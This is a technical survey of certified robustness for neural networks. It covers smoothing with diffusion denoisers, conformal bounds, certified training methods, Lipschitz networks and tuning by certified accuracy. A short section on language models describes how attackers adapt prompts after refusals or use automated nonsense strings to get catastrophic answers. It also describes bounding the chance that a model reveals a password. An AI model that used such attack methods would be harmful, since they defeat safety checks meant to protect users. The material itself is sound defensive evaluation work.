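An ordinary network performs badly on noisy images because its training data contained none. One remedy is to train it on noisy images. The other, denoised smoothing, uses a second network to remove the noise before the image reaches the classifier. The theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so it applies unchanged to the denoiser and classifier together.

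Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images, and their developers train them to recover a picture from a noisy version at many noise levels. Each level t has a constant α_t, the share of the original signal's power that remains, and the right level for smoothing is the one where

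σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

For σ = 0.5 this gives α_t = 0.8. Generating an image takes hundreds of small denoising steps, but for smoothing a single large step was faster and more accurate. The researchers suspect that every further step adds noise and destroys some information about the original image. These models expect pixel values from −1 to 1, so the radius must be halved to compare it with results on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

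The denoiser, with 552 million parameters, and the classifier, with 305 million, were both already trained, and both are far larger than a verifier can handle. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose 14 points above the previous best. The classifier alone labels 88.6 per cent of clean images correctly, and smoothing lowered that by about six points.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improved the classifier's side. The denoiser sometimes misjudges the noise and returns a picture unlike anything in the classifier's training data. They search for noise that causes such errors, using steps like those of projected gradient descent, and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting pictures. Their ImageNet figures are the highest among recent results:

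| | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, training with noise | 57–67% | 49% | 37% | 29% |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion model | 77–83% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, diffusion model and fine-tuning | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% |

The ranges arise because the best σ differs between radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for their 74 per cent runs from 64 to 82 per cent. This interval is too wide to show an improvement over the 71.1 per cent that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. The lead at radius 1.5, however, is large enough to be convincing.

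The 2026 results on ImageNet do not reach these figures. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7 per cent certified accuracy at radius 1.5 and 72.3 per cent clean accuracy. The method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) also certifies fewer images than the diffusion methods, but runs 9 to 12 times as fast.

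Certifying an image with 10,000 noisy copies takes 10,000 passes through both networks, so speed matters. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. If that is the time for each noisy copy, certifying one photograph takes about four hours of computing. If it is the time for a whole batch, certification takes about eight minutes. Both are too slow for a live camera. At eight minutes per image, certifying 1,000 test images for a release decision is practical, since it would take five or six days on one processor and the work is easy to divide among many.

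*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the network passes that ordinary smoothing needs. The method approximates the network near the image by a linear function, calculates how noise would spread through it and draws the votes from the resulting distribution. On small devices this was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing. The confidence bound accounts for chance in the simulated votes but not for differences between simulated and real votes, though Lin, Mazumder and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that the certificates remain valid. A cautious team would still recheck a sample of the certificates with real noisy copies, particularly at large σ, where a linear approximation is least accurate.

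### Sampling compared with a deterministic proof

Some deterministic methods also certify ImageNet classifiers. They use a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most Kd. Dividing the margin by K gives a certified radius in one pass through the network. But K is usually far too large to be useful unless the designers control it in every layer.

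In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a network entirely from operations that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, such as rotations and shifts. With two billion parameters, it reached 41.0 per cent clean accuracy on ImageNet and 22.4 per cent certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1, the latter eight percentage points above earlier networks of this kind. Diffusion-based smoothing certifies more than twice as many images at that radius and has much higher clean accuracy.

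In exchange, the deterministic certificate has no error probability and covers the network that the team deploys. With smoothing, each certificate has a chance of up to 0.1 per cent of being wrong, so up to ten of 10,000 might be wrong. This is negligible next to the sampling error of the test set, but it matters more for a system that certifies millions of predictions.

Cullen and colleagues point out that smoothing needs only enough memory to run the model, while bound propagation needs memory that grows with the network. They also note that direct comparisons of computing requirements are rare because the yearly verification competition leaves out smoothing. For a small network with an ℓ∞ specification, a verifier is usually the better tool. Smoothing makes sense for a large image classifier when the specification uses the ℓ2 norm and the system can run the model the many times that voting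 requires.

### Conformal methods

When a network is too large to verify formally and too slow to run thousands of times per prediction, conformal methods can still give a weaker guarantee for the unmodified network. The statistical method that Kaulen and colleagues list for NNV is a conformal method.

Certifying by random sampling relies on a ranking argument that requires no knowledge of the network. Suppose we draw 99 random inputs from the specified set, compute the margin on each and note the lowest. We then draw one more input in the same way. Each of the 100 inputs is equally likely to have the lowest margin, so the probability that the new input's margin is below the earlier minimum is at most 1 in 100.

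In the small example network from the previous section, the margin is 0.2 plus the distance of x from zero, so the true minimum is 0.2. The lowest of 99 random margins would typically be about 0.21. A larger sample supports a stronger statement. With 6,905 inputs, the team can be 99.9 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of the set has a margin below the lowest one observed.

The same ranking works for other scores. A tool can fit a simple model to the network's outputs, compute the simple model's range and widen that range by an error bound obtained from the ranking. The widened range contains the network's output for nearly all random inputs.

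A guarantee that covers nearly all inputs in a set can still leave some that an attacker could find. If counterexamples fill one millionth of the set, 6,905 random inputs have a 99.3 per cent chance of missing them all, while a gradient-based attack may find one in seconds. Smoothing also samples at random, but it limits what an attacker can do because its vote changes only gradually as the input changes. A conformal result for the original network provides no such limit. It suits sensor noise or natural variation, provided the team can specify how these are distributed.

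### Language models

A large language model can give many acceptable answers to the same prompt, so it makes little sense to require that its output stay unchanged. It is also too large for the usual verifiers, which struggle even with transformers of 70,000 parameters. A team can instead certify how often the model gives a bad answer.

Isha Chaudhary, Gagandeep Singh and colleagues call this quantitative certification. The specification has a probability distribution over prompts and a test that marks each answer as good or bad. The team draws prompts from the distribution, marks the model's answers and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of bad answers. For example, three bad answers to 200 prompts put the rate between 0.3 and 4.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

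In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025), Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues applied the approach to conversations of several turns. They linked questions of similar meaning in a graph and drew conversations as random paths through it, so a dangerous request could follow several related ones, as it might in a real conversation. In other versions, they drew questions without regard to the links or adapted the path when the model refused to answer. For the worst model, the lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic answer reached 70 per cent. This is strong evidence against the model, but a team would need an upper bound close to zero to support a release.

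Even a low upper bound on the rate of bad answers gives little protection against someone who chooses the prompts. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, a person who sends 1,000 random prompts from the distribution has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one bad answer, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will usually need fewer. An attacker may also use prompts that the distribution never produces, such as a string of meaningless characters found by an automated search, and the bound does not apply to those. Adding hostile prompts to the distribution, such as known attacks, helps only against attacks of that kind.

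The bound also depends on how accurately the answers are graded. If an automated judge misses a third of the bad answers, the true rate of bad answers is 1.5 times the measured rate. The team should have people check a random sample of the judge's decisions and widen the bound to account for the judge's errors.

Smoothing can offer some protection against chosen inputs when the model also accepts images. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a classifier that sorts the model's answers into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless, so that a vote can again be taken over the answers to noisy copies of the input. Generating an answer for each copy is slow, so the paper also examines how the radius grows with the number of copies, with the aim of using fewer. The certificate covers only small changes to the input within its radius, not completely different requests.

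A newer deterministic approach uses the exact probability that a language model computes for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) explores the tree of possible answers to one prompt. It handles rules that, once broken, stay broken however the answer continues, such as never revealing a certain password.

Suppose that, after the first few branches, answers that ended without breaking the rule have a total probability of 0.5, answers that broke it have 0.2, and unfinished answers have the remaining 0.3. The probability of obeying the rule is then between 0.5 and 0.8. Exploring the unfinished answers further might add 0.2 to the total for obeying the rule and 0.06 to the total for breaking it, which narrows the range to 0.70–0.74. These limits have no sampling error, but they apply only to that prompt and the model's current settings.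 A team could use the method on a short list of critical prompts but would still need sampling to estimate the rate over all the others.

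## Training a network that can be certified

Whether a verifier can prove a property depends partly on how the network computes its answer, and training determines that. The margin that served as the worked example for verifiers,

m(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1.2,

equals |x| + 0.2 for every x from −1 to 1. Another network computes the same function:

m(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 0.2.

Interval bounds gave −0.8 for the original network, which proved nothing. In the rewritten network neither unit can fall below 0, so the same intervals give 0.2, the exact minimum. The two networks give the same output for every input in the range, so no test or attack there can distinguish them. Certified training favours the rewritten network because the loss contains the verifier's bounds. Ordinary training does not, and neither does adversarial training, which fits the network to attacked inputs.

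This helps explain the near-zero certified accuracy of the adversarially trained networks described earlier. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) tested such networks on more images, the first 500 of each test set, with up to 600 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 1.2 per cent at a radius of 2/255 and zero at 8/255, while accuracy under AutoAttack was 73 and 42 per cent respectively. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, certified accuracy was 17.4 per cent at 1/255, about half the accuracy under attack.

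### The worst-case loss and two ways to estimate it

Ideally, training would choose the parameters that minimise the average, over all training images x with labels y, of the worst-case loss

L* = max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so every method replaces it with an estimate. Adversarial training uses L_adv, the loss at the point that an attack finds. Since that point is one of the permitted inputs, its loss cannot exceed the maximum. Certified training puts the verifier's lower bounds on the margins into the loss instead. The true margins are never smaller than these bounds, so the resulting L_ver cannot be below the maximum:

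L_adv ≤ L* ≤ L_ver.

With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Take an image whose true minimum margin is 0.2, an attack that gets the margin down only to 0.5, and interval bounds that give −0.8:

| Estimate | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| True worst case | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Interval bounds | −0.8 | 1.17 |

Lowering L_adv may leave the true worst-case loss high, because a stronger attack might still succeed. Lowering L_ver also forces the true worst-case loss down, but part of L_ver is only approximation error. Reducing that error makes the network less flexible, which lowers its clean accuracy.

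### Training on interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues introduced the standard form of interval training in 2018. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe its schedule, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Optionally, train for a few epochs (passes through the training data) on the clean loss alone.
2. For each batch, propagate intervals of the current radius through the network and compute L_ver from the resulting margins.
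3. Update the parameters to reduce κ·L(f(x), y) + (1 − κ)·L_ver.
4. Over many epochs, raise the radius from 0 to ε and lower κ from 1 to 0.
5. Continue at the full radius.

Raising the radius gradually matters because the intervals of an untrained network are enormous. If each unit in a layer adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and every input can vary by r, the interval for the sum allows a variation of 100 × 0.1 × r = 10r, as if all the inputs moved in the worst direction at once. Five such layers can multiply the width by 100,000. At full radius, the loss would then consist almost entirely of approximation error. Starting with a tiny radius keeps the intervals narrow while the network learns to classify, and the network can adjust as they widen.

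The original schedule needed hundreds of epochs for this rise. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened it by choosing starting weights that keep interval growth constant from layer to layer and adding a penalty that stabilises the early epochs.

CROWN-IBP, from 2020, bounds every internal unit with intervals, then uses CROWN's linear relaxation to get tighter bounds on the final margins. This avoids the compute-intensive part of CROWN, which is repeating the backward calculation for each earlier layer. As the radius increases, a weight β shifts the loss from these tighter bounds to plain interval bounds.

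### Mixing attacks with bounds

The newer methods aim between L_adv and L_ver. SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, computes intervals over only a small part of the permitted set:

1. Run projected gradient descent to find a point with a high loss.
2. Centre a small box on that point, with a half-width of τε, and shift it inwards if it would extend beyond the radius.
3. Propagate intervals for the small box and use the resulting margins in the loss.

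With τ = 0.1 and a radius of 8/255, the box lets each pixel value vary by 0.8/255. The intervals start a tenth as wide as in ordinary interval training, so much less error accumulates. On a CIFAR-10 image, the box fills 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the full set's volume.

MTL-IBP (2024) simply averages the two losses:

L = α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv.

For the image in the table, α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.1 × 1.17 + 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.54. CC-IBP, a related method, averages the margins before computing the loss. The averaged margin is 0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.37, which gives a loss of 0.53. Both losses are below the true worst case of 0.60, so a low training loss no longer implies robustness. The certificate is still valid, because a sound verifier has to prove each property of the finished network, usually by branch and bound.

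In practice α is small. Melis and colleagues varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet for a related loss. As they lowered α, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

They also compiled results for the main methods from the CTBENCH benchmark, which tuned them all in one code library. Each cell gives clean and then certified accuracy in per cent:

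| Loss | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals over the full radius | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

At the two smaller radii, MTL-IBP improved clean and certified accuracy by about eight points or more over pure interval training. SABR gained nearly as much on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but on TinyImageNet it gained only about four points of clean accuracy and one of certified accuracy. At 8/255, MTL-IBP raised clean accuracy by almost six points but left certified accuracy almost unchanged. Each result comes from a single setting of the method, and comparing the whole range of settings changes the ranking somewhat.

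### Why loose bounds often train better

Networks trained on linear relaxations consistently do worse than networks trained on intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds, with less error. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations for this.

Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter bounds make the loss harder to optimise, partly because it becomes discontinuous. For example, for a unit whose input z lies between l and u, CROWN's usual rule for choosing slopes takes the lower bound ReLU(z) ≥ z if u is larger than −l, and ReLU(z) ≥ 0 otherwise. If the input range changes from [−1, 0.99] to [−1, 1.01], the lower bound on the unit's output jumps from 0 to −1, while the interval bound stays at 0. A small change in the parameters can therefore change the loss abruptly, but gradient descent relies on small changes having small effects.

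Mao and colleagues showed that interval training tightens interval bounds, while training on other relaxations does not. The rewritten network at the start of this section is an extreme case, in which the crude interval method has become exact. How loose interval bounds are on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to how loose they will be after interval training.

This tightness limits what the network learns. According to Singh and colleagues, an imprecise verifier constrains the network too much and lowers its accuracy, while a precise one makes the optimisation too complicated. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites a proof that networks certifiable by intervals are universal approximators, so in theory the restriction need not be severe, but it also cites a later result that interval certification has fundamental limits. De Palma points to recent work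 that makes tighter relaxations usable by smoothing the loss, so the advantage of intervals may not last.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiable ones, and two methods from 2026 transfer some of that advantage to certifiable networks. Both use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher, here an adversarially trained network with the same architecture.

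De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the values that enter the last layer of the teacher and student networks. If the teacher's value is 1.0 and the student's interval runs from 0.4 to 1.3, the farthest value is 0.4, so the worst squared difference is 0.6² = 0.36. CC-Dist mixes these worst-case differences with the differences at an attacked image, in the same proportion α as CC-IBP, and adds the result to the CC-IBP loss.

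Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, changes only the attack half of the MTL-IBP loss. The student is given an attacked image and trained to reproduce the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the unaltered one. If the teacher gives 90 per cent to "cat" and 5 per cent to "dog", the student's ideal margin between them is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. The usual loss has no such target and keeps falling as the margin grows. Training on attacked images is essential. A student that copied the teacher only on unaltered images, with no certified part in the loss, reached 81.32 per cent clean accuracy but 0.52 per cent under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255.

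The next table again gives clean and certified accuracy. De Palma's figures, for CC-IBP and CC-Dist, are averages over six training runs. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, appears for comparison:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, no teacher | 79.83 / 63.51 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 41.31 / 26.45 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
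| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with perturbations of up to 1/255, CC-Dist raised clean accuracy from 26.41 to 28.62 per cent and certified accuracy from 13.56 to 14.12 per cent.

Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT beats CC-Dist by up to 5.40 points of certified accuracy. That figure comes from their own rerun at 2/255, where AD-CERT reached 65.20 per cent and CC-Dist 59.80. They ran CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings and acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the gap. AD-CERT's lead is 0.65 points against De Palma's published average for CC-Dist, and CC-Dist is more than two points better on clean images. The choice between them probably depends on whether the team needs certified or clean accuracy more.

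Neither method helps much at a radius of 8/255. AD-CERT's student is almost 20 points less accurate on clean images than its teacher. SortNet, which belongs to a different family of networks whose architecture limits how fast the output can change, certifies over four points more images than any ReLU network in the comparison. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this radius.

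### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Such networks have a known Lipschitz constant K, which limits how far their scores can move. For a change of size d in the input, the margin shrinks most when the top score falls and a rival's rises by equal amounts, each Kd/√2, which reduces the margin by √2·Kd. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, therefore give the certified radius in the ℓ2 norm as

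R = m / (√2·K).

If K = 1 and the two highest scores are 2.1 and 1.5, the margin is 0.6 and the radius is 0.6/1.414 = 0.424.

K is hard to determine and to keep small. *LiST* (2026) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a safe upper bound, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give K = 1,024, and the margin of 0.6 then certifies a radius of only 0.0004. Designers therefore usually hold every layer to a constant of 1.

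ReLU already meets this limit, because it never moves two values further apart. A linear layer meets it if its weight matrix stretches no input, which is true of orthogonal matrices, meaning rotations and reflections. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them:

- Add a penalty for departures from orthogonality. This is simple but gets only close to the limit, so it gives no strict guarantee.
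- Compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that always yields a permitted matrix. In two dimensions, for example, a free parameter t can stand for a rotation by the angle t.
- Start from orthogonal matrices and restrict each training step to other orthogonal matrices.

Training has to enlarge the margin m as well as keep the Lipschitz constant K small, because tiny margins give certificates too small to be useful. One way is to use the loss max(0, √2·K·ε − m), which is zero once the image is certified at radius ε. Another is to add a temperature to the cross-entropy loss. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), this single setting controls how much accuracy the network trades for robustness.

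This approach does not work for standard transformers. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so the output can change arbitrarily fast and no finite K exists. Researchers have built modified attention layers with a finite K, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, the two-billion-parameter deterministic alternative to smoothing, trains its orthogonal matrices directly. An exact step requires a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues noticed that large networks need small steps, for which the first few terms of the exponential's series are accurate enough. To correct the small errors that still build up, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch.

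They also had to replace convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels. They proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, given that the image wraps around at its edges. Such a convolution merely shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and lets the orthogonal matrices mix them. Their best results, in per cent, are:

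| Dataset | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

The CIFAR networks also trained on images generated by a diffusion model. Without these images, larger networks gained clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting to a small dataset.

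These radii use the ℓ2 norm, so the table is not directly comparable with the ℓ∞ results above, but an ℓ2 certificate also covers sufficiently small ℓ∞ changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of √3072 × 2/255, or 0.435, so a certificate at that radius covers every ℓ∞ change up to 2/255. The last column uses a slightly smaller radius, 0.424. LipNeXt would therefore certify about 55 per cent of images against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255, compared with AD-CERT's 65 per cent, but with 13 points more clean accuracy and no branch and bound. Part of its accuracy advantage comes from its size and the extra images.

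LipNeXt's training steps are approximate and use low-precision arithmetic, so a team should compute the largest stretching factor of each trained matrix before relying on K = 1.

### Altered training data

All these methods assume that nobody has tampered with the training data. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) drops that assumption. It replaces every training value with an interval, trains on the intervals and obtains a range for each parameter. If every network within those ranges classifies a test input correctly, even after a small change to that input, no tampering within the training intervals could have caused an error. The ranges widen with every training step, because subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, and this weakens the guarantees. On a set of points in two interleaved half-circles, certified accuracy was 75 per cent at a radius of 0.001.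 On handwritten 1s and 7s, it was 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, at a radius of 0.0001, about a fortieth of a brightness step. Starting from a network trained on 100 trusted examples raised these figures. The method can show how sensitive a small training run is to its data, but it is far from certifying the image classifiers above.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Every certifiable network in these tables is less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary ones. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that a conflict between robustness and accuracy can be unavoidable, and proved it for a simple artificial distribution. As a made-up example, suppose each input has a strong feature, which indicates the right class 95 per cent of the time and which no permitted change can reverse, and a faint feature, which is always right but has the value ε/2 for one class and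 −ε/2 for the other. A classifier that uses the faint feature is 100 per cent accurate, but an attacker can always fool it. One that uses the strong feature is 95 per cent accurate with or without an attacker.

In this example, two inputs with the same strong feature and different labels can be only ε apart. Mangal and colleagues object on similar grounds to the assumptions of Tsipras and colleagues, under which the classes overlap and two nearly identical inputs can have different correct labels. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in standard datasets and argue for assuming that the classes are at least 2ε apart.

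Under that assumption the conflict disappears. Let d_A(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible input of class A, let d_B(x) be the same for class B, and choose the class with the smaller distance. For an input of class A, d_A is 0 and d_B is at least 2ε, so the margin d_B − d_A is at least 2ε. Moving the input by d changes each distance by at most d and the margin by at most 2d, so the prediction cannot change before d reaches ε. This classifier makes no mistakes, is robust, and can be certified with only a division. Mangal and colleagues cite a stronger 2023 result by Leino, one of their co-authors, that for any separated distribution there is a function whose margin divided by K is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

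The argument proves that a good classifier exists, but not that training can find it. Computing d_A requires knowing every possible input of class A, and a team has only a sample of those inputs. Mangal and colleagues concede that approximating Leino's function takes more network capacity than robustness alone requires.

Experiments suggest that much of the accuracy lost in certified training is due to training methods and limited resources. Moving from pure interval training to MTL-IBP raised both clean and certified accuracy, so the earlier networks had not reached a fixed limit. More parameters and generated images raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy from 85.0 to 92.7 per cent and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2 to 81.7 per cent. Yang and colleagues therefore seem right that standard datasets do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness at small radii. At larger radii,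 some trade-off exists because permitted changes can alter the correct label. Teams should still plan for some loss of accuracy, since no known method avoids it.

### Certified training or a check afterwards

Mangal and colleagues argue that certification is mainly useful when it starts in training, chiefly for reasons of speed. If a network is trained for a fast, crude verifier, that verifier can be used in operation. Otherwise, the network needs a slow verifier that often fails. They cite 2021 results in which verifiers needed up to five minutes per case to settle 80 per cent of the cases on a small, adversarially trained network.

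Singh and colleagues instead propose a development cycle that starts with training for accuracy, followed by verification and repair. They too recommend certified training for networks that have to meet specifications, so the main disagreement is over whether a network trained without it is worth verifying.

For image classifiers that must withstand changes to every pixel, Mangal and colleagues have the stronger argument. In De Palma's experiment, the verifier certified 1.2 per cent of 500 CIFAR-10 images for the teacher and 64.4 per cent of the same images for the student, for perturbations of up to 2/255. Verifiers have improved greatly since 2021, but not enough to close a gap this large.

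Their claim is too broad for networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks were trained without certified methods, yet current tools settle every competition problem on them. Checking a finished network can also produce counterexamples, which are useful even if most of the proofs fail. Certified training prepares a network for the radius and type of input change used in its loss, so a specification written after deployment will still need a separate check.

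A team can use a small test to find out whether it needs certified training. It can train an ordinary network first, run the verifier on a hundred test inputs and measure the share left undecided. If that share is small, ordinary training followed by verification and repair will probably be enough. If nearly all the inputs that withstand attack are left undecided, the team should switch to certified training before it spends time on tuning.

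## Tuning and selecting models by certified accuracy

Every certified training method has hyperparameters, settings that the team chooses before a run starts. They include the learning rate, the number of epochs over which the radius rises, and trade-off weights such as α in MTL-IBP. Changing many of these settings raises clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy, or the reverse, so tuning has two objectives and rarely produces a single best model.

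### Two objectives and the Pareto front

Suppose a team has trained five networks (the figures are made up):

| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 64% |
| C | 79% | 63% |
| D | 76% | 65% |
| E | 75% | 61% |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. B dominates C and E, so the team can discard both. No model dominates A, B or D, so these three form the Pareto front. Switching from one of these three to another improves one measure but worsens the other.

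Researchers have mostly reported one trade-off between clean and certified accuracy per method, chosen by different rules. *CTBENCH* tuned for certified accuracy alone, which would select D here and give up four percentage points of clean accuracy for one of certified accuracy. Maximizing the sum of the two accuracies would select B. Two methods can therefore swap places in a ranking just because their inventors preferred different trade-offs.

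A team can base the choice on how it expects attackers to behave. If an attacker alters a random share q of the inputs, the expected accuracy is at least

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · certified accuracy.

This gives 82 − 22q for A, 80 − 16q for B and 76 − 11q for D. A is best if the attacker alters less than a third of the inputs, and D is best only if the attacker alters more than 80 per cent of them.

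### Searching for the whole front

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen and colleagues searched for the front of each method instead of one point. For each method and benchmark they did the following:

1. Set wide ranges for 12 to 14 hyperparameters, including some that earlier work had left fixed, such as the optimiser.
2. Train ten networks with random settings. Measure each one's clean accuracy and the share of images that cheap bounds can certify, starting with intervals and using CROWN only where the cheaper bounds fail.
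3. Fit a statistical model that predicts both measures for untried settings, along with its own uncertainty. Train the next network with the settings that it expects to extend the front most, and repeat up to 100 networks.
4. Run the whole search three times with different random seeds and merge the three fronts.
5. If more than five models remain, group those with nearly identical results and keep one from each group.
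6. Run the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on the remaining models, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, and draw the final front.

The third step, Bayesian optimisation, measures progress by the area that the front dominates on a plot of clean against certified accuracy. In the made-up example, a new model with 81 per cent clean and 62 per cent certified accuracy would fit between A and B and add a rectangle of one point by two to that area. The search also requires minimum accuracies, such as 60 per cent clean and 40 per cent certified on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, to avoid running trials on networks too inaccurate to be useful.

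### What better tuning changed

The next table gives one model from each front, in clean and then certified accuracy. The brackets show the change in points from the *CTBENCH* result for the same method:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 69.18 / 55.99 (+1.7 / 0) | 50.98 / 35.35 (+2.5 / +0.1) | 32.12 / 21.60 (+5.4 / +1.8) |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 (+8.7 / +3.8) | 52.47 / 34.41 (+4.2 / +1.8) | 30.82 / 22.20 (+2.4 / +0.1) |
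| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 (+2.3 / +0.8) | 56.06 / 34.26 (+3.4 / −1.1) | 42.10 / 27.42 (+11.5 / +6.5) |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 (+1.1 / +0.1) | 54.18 / 35.27 (−0.1 / −0.1) | 39.75 / 30.67 (+3.8 / +2.9) |

Earlier researchers had clearly under-tuned some of the older methods. With better tuning, SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 shrank from 6.5 points to 3.5. The original gap was larger partly because later work had dropped the gradual shift from the clean loss to the certified loss, which mattered for both of the older methods.

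No method is best in every setting. At the two smaller radii, SABR is better for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certifying the most images, although the difference is small on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. The highest certified accuracy at this radius was 35.74 per cent for MTL-IBP and 35.35 per cent for plain interval training, a method from 2018. Progress at 8/255 has therefore been very small, at least for ReLU networks trained on interval bounds.

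Tuning an existing method can improve accuracy as much as switching to a new one. One of the tuned SABR networks reached 81.96 per cent clean and 64.11 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, almost the same as De Palma's CC-Dist, which needs a robust teacher. The comparison favours SABR, because its figures come from a single selected run and De Palma's are averages over six. Still, a team should probably tune its current method before adopting a more complicated one.

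### Timeouts and cheap stand-ins

For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training the 300 networks took 237 hours on one graphics processor, and verifying the selected few took 1,311 hours. Kaulen and colleagues found that a time limit of 100 seconds per image instead of 1,000 would have left the CIFAR-10 fronts largely the same. It would have cut total verification time at 2/255 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP, and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR.

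The paper describes this as a saving of more than tenfold, but its totals show savings by factors of 6.3 and 7.0. Cutting the time limit tenfold can save at most a factor of ten, and only if every image uses the full 1,000 seconds. On TinyImageNet the limit had to stay at 250 seconds, which roughly halved the time.

A shorter time limit leaves more images undecided, which lowers every model's certified accuracy. The ranking stays the same if the models' accuracies fall by similar amounts. That is likely for networks of the same architecture but less so when their sizes differ, because larger networks tend to take longer to verify. A team comparing architectures should check the ranking with a longer limit on a sample of images.

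Reducing the number of trials did more harm. Fifty trials per search usually gave a good approximation, but for SABR on TinyImageNet the dominated area grew by another 7 per cent between the 50th and 75th trials. If a team already has good published settings for a similar task, it can keep them and vary only the main trade-off weight. Kaulen and colleagues tried this with 20 values of α for MTL-IBP. The resulting front was about as good as the full search's at 8/255 and somewhat worse at 2/255.

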